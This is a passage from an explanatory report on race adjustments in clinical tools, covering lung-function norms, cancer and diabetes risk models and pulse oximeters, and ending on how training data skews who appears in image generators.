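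Cotton dust damages the lungs, and in 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard for workplaces that produce it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that the standard required a race-specific scaling factor in lung tests to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants. Without the factor, a mill that compared everyone with a white norm would have rejected more Black applicants. The current cotton rules still use race-specific norms.

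Two decades later, a company used the same kind of adjustment against Black workers. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a Baltimore lawsuit over lung damage from asbestos. The manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers could not join the suit because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. Judge Joseph Kaplan rejected the argument in March 1999. The adjustment had helped Black applicants qualify for jobs by classifying their lungs as healthier, and for the same reason it would have kept Black claimants from receiving compensation.

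Khazanchi and colleagues also point to a neglected finding in the 1974 study of asbestos workers that popularized race adjustment. Among 244 men without symptoms, the researchers found no evidence that Black and white workers needed different breathing capacity to reach the same level of exercise. If that is right, fitness for hard physical work depends on a person's actual breathing capacity and can be judged without adjusting for race. The Social Security Administration's tables for total disability do not adjust for race. Without the adjustment, however, any job with a minimum lung volume would exclude more Black applicants, which the cotton standard was meant to prevent.

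### How many people would be reclassified

In 2024 a team led from Harvard Medical School estimated the effects of switching the whole United States from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global. The researchers used data on 369,077 people from five sources, including national health surveys, the UK Biobank and the American lung transplant list. They scaled the survey results up to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete a good breathing test. About 12.5 million people would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing.

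| Projected change | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume with a normal ratio | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate or severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Moderate or severe work impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Ineligible for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Black veterans' disability payments would rise by 17.1% and white veterans' would fall by 1.15%. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain. Most would receive an extra $1,991 or $4,110 a year, while 2.9% would receive $27,600. About 150,000 white veterans would lose $1,991 or $4,110 a year.

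Some of these numbers overstate the practical effect. The country has about a million active firefighters, so most of the people whose eligibility would change will never apply. The payments also depend on agencies adopting the new norm. As of July 2025, the VA, OSHA and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health still required race-based equations in some programs, according to Khazanchi and colleagues. In July 2024, the AMA's editorial panel had accepted their proposal to drop race, but the change had not yet appeared in the guides.

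White patients can also lose access to things that require a low score. Trials of cystic fibrosis drugs often accept only people whose FEV1 is between 40% and 90% of predicted. *Spirometry thresholds for clinical trial eligibility* calculates that switching norms would make more than 700 of the 8,182 people in the UK's cystic fibrosis registry newly ineligible for a trial with a 90% ceiling. Their scores would rise above the ceiling without any change in their lungs.

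The Harvard team also compared how well the two norms predicted 11 outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital admission, new lung disease and death. It used the C statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the chance that a random person with the outcome scored lower than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The two norms predicted the outcomes about equally well, with differences in the C statistic between −0.008 and 0.011. For death from any cause within 10 years, both had a C statistic of 0.620.

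Changing the norm affects millions of people but has little effect on accuracy as measured by the C statistic. That statistic depends only on how people are ranked, and a new norm shifts everyone in a racial group by a similar proportion, so their order within the group hardly changes. The statistic also ignores where the cutoff falls. For most outcomes, the averaged norm at the usual cutoff missed fewer cases among Black participants but raised more false alarms. It did the reverse for white and Hispanic participants.

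### What surgeons did with the lower number

Before removing part of a lung, surgeons estimate how much lung function the patient will have left. In a 2023 experiment, researchers randomly assigned 225 American heart and chest surgeons to read one of three versions of a lung cancer case. The versions differed only in the norm used to estimate FEV1 after surgery.

| Norm used in the case | Estimated FEV1 after surgery | Surgeons recommending lobectomy |
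|---|---|---|
| Race-specific, African American | 49% of predicted | 79.2% |
| Race-specific, other or multiracial | 45% of predicted | 61.7% |
| Race-neutral | 42% of predicted | 52.8% |

A lobectomy removes one of the lung's lobes and can cure early cancer. When surgeons responded to a written case, a seven-point drop in estimated lung function cut their recommendations for the operation by about a third. The effect in practice may be smaller, because a written case gives one number more prominence than a full medical record would. At Stanford, by contrast, changes in estimated kidney function had no meaningful effect on referrals to specialists.

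The surgeons seem to have assumed that a lower percentage meant a sicker patient, which makes sense when two patients share a norm but is misleading when only the norm has changed. No formal cutoff explains their reaction. Ajay Sheshadri, a lung specialist at MD Anderson Cancer Center, told ReachMD that patients need extra testing if their predicted function after surgery is below 60%, with a second cutoff at 30%. All three estimates are between those cutoffs.

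The experiment can't show which group of surgeons was right. If the race-specific norm overstates a Black patient's lung reserves, the surgeons who saw the result based on it were recommending a riskier operation than they thought. If it doesn't, the surgeons who saw the race-neutral result were denying him a possible cure. Sheshadri's own study of lung surgery found that the two norms predicted complications equally well, but neither predicted them very well. He considers the 60% and 30% cutoffs somewhat arbitrary because risk rises gradually as lung function falls.

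### Soldiers and firefighters

The American military tests some service members' lungs before sending them abroad. Holley, Oweis and colleagues (2025), in *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry*, applied both norms to 1,632 people on active duty. Among the 155 whom existing rules would have sent for testing, the averaged norm raised the number of Black personnel with abnormal results from 5 to 14 (16.7% to 46.7%) and lowered the number of white personnel from 6 to 3. Abnormal results under either norm did not predict worse breathing symptoms during or after deployment. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives the military little reason to keep the nine additional Black personnel from deploying.

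In *Towards a Race-Neutral System of Pulmonary Function Test Results Interpretation*, Baugh, Adegunsoye and colleagues (2023) show how the switch affects four invented Black firefighters. A 22-year-old applicant's result falls from 77% of predicted to 69%, just under a 70% requirement, and his job offer is put on hold. A 50-year-old with a cough has a result that changes from normal to low, which leads doctors to find and treat sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A 60-year-old who can no longer work qualifies for disability. For a 62-year-old with lung cancer, predicted lung function after surgery falls from 31% to 29%, below the 30% line.

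All four stories end well. Exercise tests show that the applicant can do the job and that the cancer patient can survive the operation. Baugh and colleagues wrote these endings, so the cases show how the norm can affect people but not how often it does. The endings also depend on somebody paying for a second test and on an employer willing to wait for it. Still, the exercise test makes sense because lung volume was only a stand-in for the ability to fight fires or withstand surgery. Baugh and colleagues know of no systematic data on whether, or how much, reduced lung function affects a firefighter's performance.

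### Whether the new abnormal results are real disease

If the Black patients whose results became abnormal have undetected lung disease, their lungs should deteriorate faster than healthy lungs. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined this in the records of 24,662 patients who had repeated tests at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. Switching to race-neutral coefficients made FEV1 or FVC newly abnormal for 19.2% of Black patients and newly normal for 15.0% of white patients.

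Black patients whose FEV1 became abnormal under the new norm lost 2.06% of it a year, compared with 1.59% for those who stayed normal and 1.89% for those who stayed abnormal. White patients whose FEV1 became normal lost 1.82% a year, closer to the 1.97% of those who stayed normal than to the 2.45% of those who stayed abnormal. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new categories appear accurate.

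The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Only 110 Black patients had a newly abnormal FEV1, and the 95% confidence interval for their yearly loss runs from 0.64% to 3.47%, which easily includes the rate among those who stayed normal. None of the differences was statistically significant. The pattern also didn't appear in FVC, which the newly abnormal Black patients lost at about the same rate as the normal ones. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or dropped out before a later test could record their decline. That is possible, but they had no data on deaths.

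### The claim hidden in an average

GLI-Global has no term for polluted air, dangerous work or poverty, and people often describe it as making no assumptions about them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any averaged norm implies one. If part of the gap between Black and white lung function comes from harmful exposures, that part is damage, and a norm shouldn't count it as healthy. If the rest is a harmless difference, a norm that ignores it will label healthy people ill. Where the averaged norm falls between the two older norms therefore amounts to a claim about how much of the gap is damage:

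implied share = (averaged norm − Black norm) ÷ (white norm − Black norm)

If the white norm for the man in the earlier example is 4.0 liters, the implied share is (3.77 − 3.4) ÷ (4.0 − 3.4), or 62%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also got 62% when they compared the norms across 2,089 Black adults in a national survey, and they got 39% for Asian adults.

They compare this with a 2025 estimate, from a study they both worked on, that social factors account for 26.3% of the gap between Black and white Americans and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and white Americans. The difference could affect the man's career. Setting the norm 26.3% of the way from the Black norm to the white norm would make it 3.56 liters and put him at 81.5% of predicted. He would be back in the mildest COPD grade, without an impairment rating and eligible to fight fires. If all of the gap were damage, the norm would be 4.0 liters and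 he would be at 72.5%.

The 62% figure comes from a decision about representation, to give four groups equal weight, rather than from a finding about lungs. The 26.3% figure isn't a safe replacement, because it reflects only the exposures recorded in a survey, which may miss the air people breathed as children. Sheshadri thinks that any role for genetic ancestry is minimal and that most of the gap comes from socioeconomic factors and access to preventive care. If he is right, even the 62% figure is too low.

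Harmful exposures might justify raising the norm for Black patients, but not lowering it for white patients, which the averaged norm also does. A white man of the same age and height with an FEV1 of 3.1 liters is at 77.5% of the old norm and 82% of the new one. He may lose a diagnosis or a payment only because his norm now includes groups with lower average lung function.

### A norm without race gives a score that varies with race

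Under the race-specific norms, a Black man and a white man with the average lung volume for their groups both score 100%. Scores are distributed similarly in each group, so they satisfy independence. Under the averaged norm in the example, which doesn't use race, the Black man scores 90% and the white man 106%, so scores vary with race.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that doctors had good evidence for preferring a single norm. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that a given FVC in liters carried the same risk of death for Black and white patients, and several later studies supported this finding. Scores from a single norm therefore come close to sufficiency. Race-specific scores don't, because 85% of predicted means 2.9 liters for the Black man and 3.4 liters for a white man of the same age and height, and the smaller volume carries a higher risk.

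Removing race moved the kidney equation further from sufficiency, because the same creatinine level indicated better kidney function in Black patients than in other patients. But the same lung volume seems to indicate the same risk in both groups, and a single norm keeps that information. Whether removing race makes a score more or less informative depends on what the measurement indicates in each group.

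Sufficiency suits a clinic, where a doctor wants to know how much danger a patient is in. The case for independence is stronger in hiring, especially if the test is a poor predictor of who can do the work, because the averaged norm would then exclude more Black applicants for no benefit. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that the medical studies discovered this conflict between uses by experiment, although the impossibility theorems had already made it predictable.

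The case for sufficiency supports using one norm for everyone, but any single norm would achieve sufficiency. If doctors judged everyone by the old white norm, the same score would still mean the same volume for two people of the same age, sex and height. We therefore can't use evidence that equal volumes carry equal risk to choose between norms of 3.56, 3.77 and 4.0 liters, and the man's job and benefits depend on that choice.

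### Why a bad equation predicted death better

One way to choose among norms is to see which best predicts illness and death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this idea with an equation they knew was bad, which assigned the same expected FEV1 to everyone, whether a tall man of 25 or a short woman of 80. They compared it with the two real norms, among people who had smoked or had a lung diagnosis or symptoms. On the measure they used, as with the C statistic, 0.5 means no better than chance.

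| Outcome | Race-specific | Race-averaged | Same norm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Overnight hospital stay in past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Wheezing in past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The bad equation was much better at predicting death because it divided everyone's FEV1 by the same number, which left the effect of age in the score. Old people have low FEV1 and are more likely to die, so a low score predicts death even in someone whose lungs are excellent for their age. A proper norm removes the effect of age so that the score can help doctors detect disease, but this makes it a weaker predictor of death. The bad equation had no such advantage in predicting wheezing.

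Race can distort a test of accuracy in the same way. If Black Americans die younger for reasons unrelated to their lungs, a score that runs lower in Black people will partly reflect that risk and look more accurate. This may partly explain the averaged norm's small lead over the race-specific one. The same problem complicates the finding that equal lung volumes carry equal risk, because that pattern could also appear if smaller lungs were harmless and Black patients faced extra danger from something else. The Harvard team's result is reassuring evidence that dropping race doesn't make the score less useful for ranking patients, but it can't establish which norm describes healthy lungs.

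A lung function norm can't be checked directly, because it describes the lungs a patient would have had without disease, which nobody can measure. A kidney equation can be checked against a measured filtration rate. Testing a lung norm on healthy volunteers doesn't settle whether it is right, because a norm averaged across racial groups will be wrong for each group by design, and volunteers who seem healthy may already have some lung damage from the air they breathe.

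### Relying less on the norm

In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) respond to this uncertainty by asking doctors to reexamine decisions that depend on fixed thresholds. Both helped create GLI-Global, and they stress that all reference equations have limitations. The thresholds for work are especially weak. Khazanchi and colleagues found no published rationale for the AMA's original percentages, and early research found that exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 could differ from measured capacity by as much as 150%.

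They propose giving more weight to symptoms, the need for oxygen and how well a person functions. They also want agencies to encourage Black workers to seek new ratings if the old norm cost them money, as the transplant network did with lost waiting time. For workers who stand to lose pay, they suggest accepting race-specific results for a limited period, though they deny that the old ratings were more accurate.

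Some agencies might prefer to keep both norms, using race-specific scores for hiring and race-averaged scores for care and compensation. This conditional adjustment would let the man in the example become a firefighter at 85% of predicted, but it would also let him claim an impairment rating at 77% on his first day. An employer could avoid this by recording his FEV1 when he starts and comparing later tests with that figure, since a fall from 2.9 liters to 2.4 is the same loss under any norm. Baugh and colleagues call a person's own results over time the best standard for judging lung function.

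## When knowing a patient's group improves a prediction

The kidney and lung equations use race to interpret a measurement. Many other medical tools use it to predict what will happen to a patient, such as whether a cancer will return after surgery. According to Durham's *Is the patient Black?*, 42 risk calculators still used race or ethnicity as of March 2025. The argument for keeping race is that two patients with otherwise identical records can face different risks, and a model that omits race will give both the same inaccurate estimate.

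### When a blank in the record means less

Having a close relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, so screening tools use family history. This information helps only if the patient knows it and someone records it. Doctors tend to have more reliable family histories for white patients, so a record that mentions no cancer in the family is less reassuring for a Black patient.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this problem in 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Most had joined the study through community health centers, and none had had colorectal cancer. Over the next 10 years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of white participants developed it. But at the start, 5.9% of Black participants had reported a family history of the disease,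 compared with 8.4% of white participants. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history.

The researchers built two models with inputs based on a National Institutes of Health risk tool, including age, sex, past screening and smoking. Only one model included race, and it let the effect of family history differ between Black and white participants. The table compares the odds of cancer for otherwise similar people. A value of 1 represents the odds for a person who reported no family history and, in the model with race, is white.

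| | Model without race | Model with race: white | Model with race: Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reported family history | 1 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 | 1.40 |

A family history strongly predicted risk for white participants but barely did so for Black participants, whose odds were higher whether or not they had a family history. Without race, the model gave family history the same modest weight for everyone. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* reports a similar pattern, with family history included in the model for white patients but not in the one for Black patients.

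Vyas and colleagues had feared that race terms would lead to Black patients getting less care, but here the race term would help them get screened. Adding race to the model raised Black participants' share of the half with higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall accuracy barely improved, with the C statistic rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

Unrecorded family histories can't explain all of this. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants had a family history, the same share as white participants reported. Then about 2.7% of those who reported none would have had one, which would raise that group's odds of cancer by about 2%, far short of 38%. Under this assumption, a reported history would also remain nearly as strong a warning for Black participants as for white ones. Some reported histories may have been wrong. Zink and colleagues also attribute the higher baseline risk to several causes,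 including unequal screening, access to care and environment. The race term therefore corrects for poor records and stands in for causes that the records leave out.

### Cancer that returns after surgery

After surgeons remove a colorectal tumor, doctors watch for its return, and they can test high-risk patients more often. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients of a large health system in Southern California. Within three years the cancer returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of white patients. Khor and colleagues attribute these differences to systemic racism. None of the inputs to their prediction models measured this racism, so race had to serve as a proxy for its effects.

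They compared a model without race with one that included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. In the table, each model flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of patients flagged among those whose cancer didn't return.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
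| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed recurrences in Hispanic patients almost four times as often as in white patients. Adding race helped it catch more recurrences in every group except white patients, but also led to more unnecessary tests. Khor and colleagues chose a low cutoff because a missed recurrence does far more harm than an extra test. By that reasoning, adding race is worthwhile for the three minority groups.

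The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Only about 60 Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the drop from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five people. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against the needless tests it causes. By that measure, adding race helped Hispanic and Asian patients but made the model slightly worse for Black and white patients. For Hispanic patients, testing everyone intensively had a higher net benefit than using any of the models. They also tried a model in which race could change the effect of every other input, but it did no better, probably because the groups were too small.

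### When the extra information changes a decision

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the most general argument for keeping race in risk assessments. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) compares two estimates of a patient's risk. P(x) is the share of people with the patient's other traits x, such as age and weight, who get the disease. P(x, z) is the share among people who also have the same recorded race z. A doctor who knows P(x, z) can ignore z, so the extra information can't make her best possible decision worse. It makes that decision better whenever including race moves some patients' estimated risk across the threshold where the best treatment changes. Manski concludes that race-free risk assessment would harm patients of all races.

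How much harm depends on how many patients cross that line and how much they lose. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, worked this out with data on about 18,000 American adults. They set the cost of screening one person at 1 and the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70, so that

net value of screening = 70 × risk − 1

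Screening for diabetes is worthwhile above a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%, which is close to the 1.5% that current guidelines imply. A model that used only age and body mass index badly underestimated risk for Asian Americans. Of those whose estimated risk was 1%, about 2% had diabetes. They would not be screened based on the model's estimate, although screening them would have a net benefit of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times its cost, or $40 if screening costs $100. The model overestimated risk for white patients, and adding family history, income and insurance didn't remove the errors.

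Even so, adding race was worth only about $1.50 per person. Asian Americans gained nearly $8 each and white Americans $1.60, while Black and Hispanic Americans gained about five cents. The average gain was small because most people are far from the cutoff. Between 93% and 97% of white, Hispanic and Black patients, and 84% of Asian patients, got the same advice with or without race. Those whose advice changed were mostly near the cutoff, where by definition screening does about as much good as harm. For Black and Hispanic patients, the harm that Manski's argument predicts exists but is tiny.

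The same group found a similar pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). They report that at least 95% of people would get the same decision with or without race. For heart disease, using a model without race was worth about as much as correctly treating 388 people in every 10,000, and adding race was worth about two more. The gain was small even though they assumed that the existing models with race were accurate, which favors including race.

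The result changes when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) for the quarter of adults at highest risk, the cutoff for heart disease risk would rise from 7.5% to about 12%. Patients just below the cutoff would then lose a lot by going without the drugs. Coots and colleagues estimate that knowing race would be worth about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients in this case. Race therefore matters most to accuracy when doctors ration care, which is also when people argue most about fairness.

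Manski's proof rests on assumptions that don't always hold. He assumes that doctors know the true risks, but real models estimate them from limited data, which may be why adding race slightly worsened Khor's results for Black patients. He also assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another, but a kidney given to one patient can't go to another. Finally, he assumes that doctors use what they know for the patient's good, which many critics of race-based tools doubt.

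### A device that misreads darker skin

Pulse oximeters show how a missing adjustment can hurt people. The device clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates blood oxygen from the light that comes out. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and many devices read too high on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* summarizes a 2020 study in which Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true figure was below 88% in 11.7% of samples from Black patients and 3.6% of samples from white patients.

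Doctors used pulse oximeter readings during the pandemic to decide who needed treatment for COVID. The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* cites research in which oximeter errors delayed treatment for Black and Hispanic patients. The harm came from a design that treated all skin alike. Because the device did not use race as an input, an audit that looked only for race terms would have missed the problem.

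Skin tone varies widely among people who share a racial label, so subtracting a few points from every Black patient's reading would be the wrong correction for many of them. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) points out that skin tone, unlike race, has accepted objective measures. Manufacturers can therefore test and adjust for skin tone itself, which causes the error.

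The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved slowly in that direction. In January 2025, it published draft guidance that would have manufacturers show that their devices work across a wide range of skin tones, according to Medtech Insight's *Pulse Oximeter Guidance Calls For Greater Diversity In Trial Populations*. The draft also covers labeling. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, which means the FDA will publish it if resources permit.

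Some companies have obtained clearance for devices without waiting for final rules. In July 2026, Pennic's *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* reported that the FDA had cleared a sensor with a typical error of 1.6 percentage points across diverse skin tones. Medtronic also has clearance for a system designed to be more reliable across skin tones. A single error figure for all patients can still hide a gap between light and dark skin, so hospitals choosing a device need separate figures for each.

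### Replacing race with something measured

A woman who has had a cesarean can try for a vaginal birth next time or schedule another cesarean. Doctors use a calculator to estimate her chance of success if she tries, and its original version lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues report in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) that these women had half the odds of a recommendation for vaginal birth. Halving the odds of success would turn a 70% chance into 54%, which could lead a doctor to discourage a woman from trying.

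Mistakes in that advice can go unnoticed. A woman who schedules a cesarean never learns whether a vaginal birth would have worked, so no one can tell from her case that the estimate was too low. The outcome also depends partly on when a doctor decides to stop a labor and operate. If doctors gave up sooner on Black women, the calculator would count this as a lower chance of success.

In 2021 the research network behind the calculator removed race and added chronic hypertension. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues say that higher rates of hypertension among Black and Hispanic women explained the differences. The calculator now gives a lower estimate to women of any race who have chronic hypertension, and a Black woman with normal blood pressure no longer gets a lower estimate because of her race. Horsfall and colleagues describe the change as a promising way to make predictions fairer without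 losing accuracy. Whether more women attempt a vaginal birth depends on doctors using the new version, which Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues expect to require continuing education.

A calculator for urinary infections in young children changed in a similar way. Doctors use it to decide whether to collect urine from a feverish child under two with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2018 version used race, which the 2022 version replaced with history of urinary infection and how long the fever has lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice from both versions.

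| Change in advice | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| From no catheter to catheter | 27 | 8 |
| From catheter to no catheter | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

The new version detected infections more evenly across Black children and others, while the total number of catheters and the average expected outcome hardly changed. The average went from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on Anderson and colleagues' scale. Over a quarter of the children got different advice, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Anderson and colleagues based the value of each outcome on what an insurer or patient might pay, so the scale may reflect little of what a catheter is like for a child. Their result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to remove race, because it suggests that using two relevant facts about the child instead can do about as much good.

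### Heart disease, surgery and fractures

In 2023 the American Heart Association released PREVENT, a set of equations that predict heart attacks, strokes and heart failure without using race. The older equations, from 2013, used race, and doctors relied on them to decide who should take statins. Removing race was one of several changes in PREVENT, which also used new data and added a measure of kidney function.

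Diao and colleagues projected the effects in *JAMA* in 2024. If doctors kept the existing cutoffs, about half of American adults would move to a lower risk category, and 14.3 million fewer would receive or qualify for statins. Another 2.6 million would lose eligibility for blood pressure drugs. The lost treatment could lead to an estimated 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over 10 years. The changes would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults.

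Removing race does not explain most of this. Coots and colleagues estimated that removing only race from the 2013 equations would leave 98% of decisions unchanged. The older equations also overestimated risk for most patients, as Horsfall and colleagues note, so any better model would be expected to predict lower risk. But removing race probably does contribute to the larger effect on Black adults, since Coots and colleagues found that predictions without race underestimated their risk. Guideline writers can prevent much of the loss by lowering the cutoff, which reflects a judgment about how much risk justifies a daily pill.

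The societies that kept race in the thoracic surgery and fracture calculators did so for accuracy. If a surgical calculator underestimated a Black patient's risk of dying, she would be consenting to an operation based on an estimate that was too low. But a higher estimate could also keep her from getting the operation, as Vyas and colleagues feared.

The fracture tool, FRAX, has separate American versions for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian patients. It predicts lower risk for Black women, which could keep them from getting drugs that strengthen bone. Manski and colleagues describe a 2020 reply to this concern from John Kanis and others, who argued that Black women receive less treatment than white women even at the same predicted risk, and that only accurate predictions can expose this. If FRAX overstated Black women's risk, nobody could tell how many of the untreated women needed treatment.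 The argument is sound as long as the race-specific predictions are right. But if Black women have fewer recorded fractures partly because doctors miss them, these predictions would hide the undertreatment that Kanis wants to reveal.

### The critics' replies

David Jones, who helped write the 2020 list of race corrections, objects that these tools force people into categories that don't fit them. He asked The EDU Ledger where Asian, Hispanic and mixed-race patients belong in a tool built around Black and white. The studies that support using race also exclude some of these patients. Zink and colleagues analyzed only Black and white participants, and Khor and colleagues left out multiracial patients because there were too few, so neither study can show whether a race term would help the people it excluded.

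Jessica Cerdeña of the University of Connecticut asks how doctors are supposed to observe race. A doctor who guesses from appearance is profiling the patient. The race a patient reports may not match how other people treat them, and that treatment may be what affects their health. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) addresses a related statistical problem that arises when studies and clinics classify a trait such as race differently.

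Manski accepts that race is a crude social category but argues that crude information is better than none. He also argues that a predictor can be useful without a causal explanation. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer, for example, without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. He is right, but knowing the cause helps doctors judge whether a pattern found in one place or decade will hold in another, and it helps researchers decide what to measure instead of race.

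The most serious objection is that a race term can preserve the inequality it reflects. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues describe a program that offered extra help to patients with complex needs. Its algorithm estimated need from past use of health care. Black patients had received less care because they faced more barriers to it, so the program passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it enrolled. The algorithm didn't use race, but adding it would probably have made the problem worse, because the model could then have predicted Black patients' lower use of care more accurately.

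Hospital admission raises the same concern, since it depends on a doctor's decision as well as the patient's illness. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that including race may make a model underestimate some groups' chance of admission, and suggests using race to audit such models instead. Defenders of using race in prediction largely share this concern. Coots and colleagues caution that race can increase the error when the recorded outcome is itself biased, and Manski endorses advice to check what an algorithm predicts before arguing about its inputs.

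Critics also fear that using race will discourage the search for better predictors. Manski expects improved data on genes and environments to make race unnecessary, perhaps in 20 years. Jones replied that people had already been promising this for 20 years and had done little because "it's so easy just to use race." Toni Eyssallenne, a New York City health official, told Durham that doctors now demand rigorous proof before removing race, though nobody demanded it before adding race. Her complaint is fair, but patients who would lose a correct diagnosis if race were removed still have an interest in good evidence, even if others failed to collect it earlier.

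Direct measurement would settle many of these disputes. Blood pressure replaced race in the birth calculator, and cystatin C can nearly replace it in kidney testing. But researchers must first find out what to measure. In the diabetes study, predictions that accounted for factors including family history, income, insurance and access to food still had large errors for Asian Americans.

### Questions to ask before adding or removing race

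Horsfall and colleagues report that a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context. The cases above suggest five questions about that context.

1. What does the tool estimate? Blood oxygen has a true value that a laboratory can check. Hospital admission and past use of care depend partly on how doctors have treated people, so a race term may teach the model to repeat that treatment.

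2. What does race stand for? It may stand for poor records, skin tone, an untreated illness or the effects of discrimination. If nobody knows, the developers should at least test whether the pattern holds among patients who weren't in the original data.

3. Which decision follows? A better prediction is worth little if almost everyone gets the same advice. An expert panel that wrote guidance on these tools, known as GUIDE, also separates choices that a patient and doctor make together from the rationing of scarce care. Accuracy is the main concern in a shared choice. When care is scarce, even an accurate prediction can lead to an unfair distribution.

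4. Who bears each error? A false alarm may mean an extra blood test, a catheter or a lost job, and a missed case may mean a late diagnosis or a death. These costs can fall on different groups, so an average over all patients can hide them.

5. Is there a better measurement, and can clinics get it for every patient? A test that only well-funded hospitals can afford would leave everyone else with the old choice between a crude adjustment and none.

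## Image generators: why developers adjust who appears

An image generator can't leave out race the way a risk calculator can, because anyone it draws will look like a member of some group. When a user types "a doctor" without specifying sex, age or skin color, the software fills in these details from patterns in its training data. It tends to fill them in the same way every time, and developers set out to correct this.

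### Where the skew comes from

Stable Diffusion is a widely used family of diffusion models that anyone can download. Its developers added random noise to captioned pictures from the web and trained the models to remove it. To make a new picture, a model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the prompt. If most training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model asked for a doctor will usually produce a man.

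Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely image generators' output follows the data. They used software to label almost 200 million people in a public set of captioned web images. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women. About 28% looked white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, although more than half gave no clear sign of race. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client," the researchers compared the share of women in the captioned pictures with the share in images from two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which had learned from similar data. A straight line explained about 64% of the variation, so simple counts of who appears beside which word predict most of the gender skew. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these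 words with people who weren't white.

Generators can also seem to exaggerate the most common case. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared training pictures with generated ones for 62 jobs and found that the gender split in the generated pictures was, on average, 12.6 percentage points further from even. Much of this difference came from how people write captions. Captions named the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, so men make up a larger share of the pictures captioned just "mechanic" than of all mechanic pictures. A user's prompt resembles these plain captions. Women made up 25% of all engineers in the training pictures, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender, and 10% of the generated engineers. When the researchers compared prompts with similar captions, the average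 difference fell to 4.4 points.

Some of the remaining exaggeration probably comes from guidance, a setting that makes pictures match the prompt more closely. At each step the software makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then pushes further in the direction of the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

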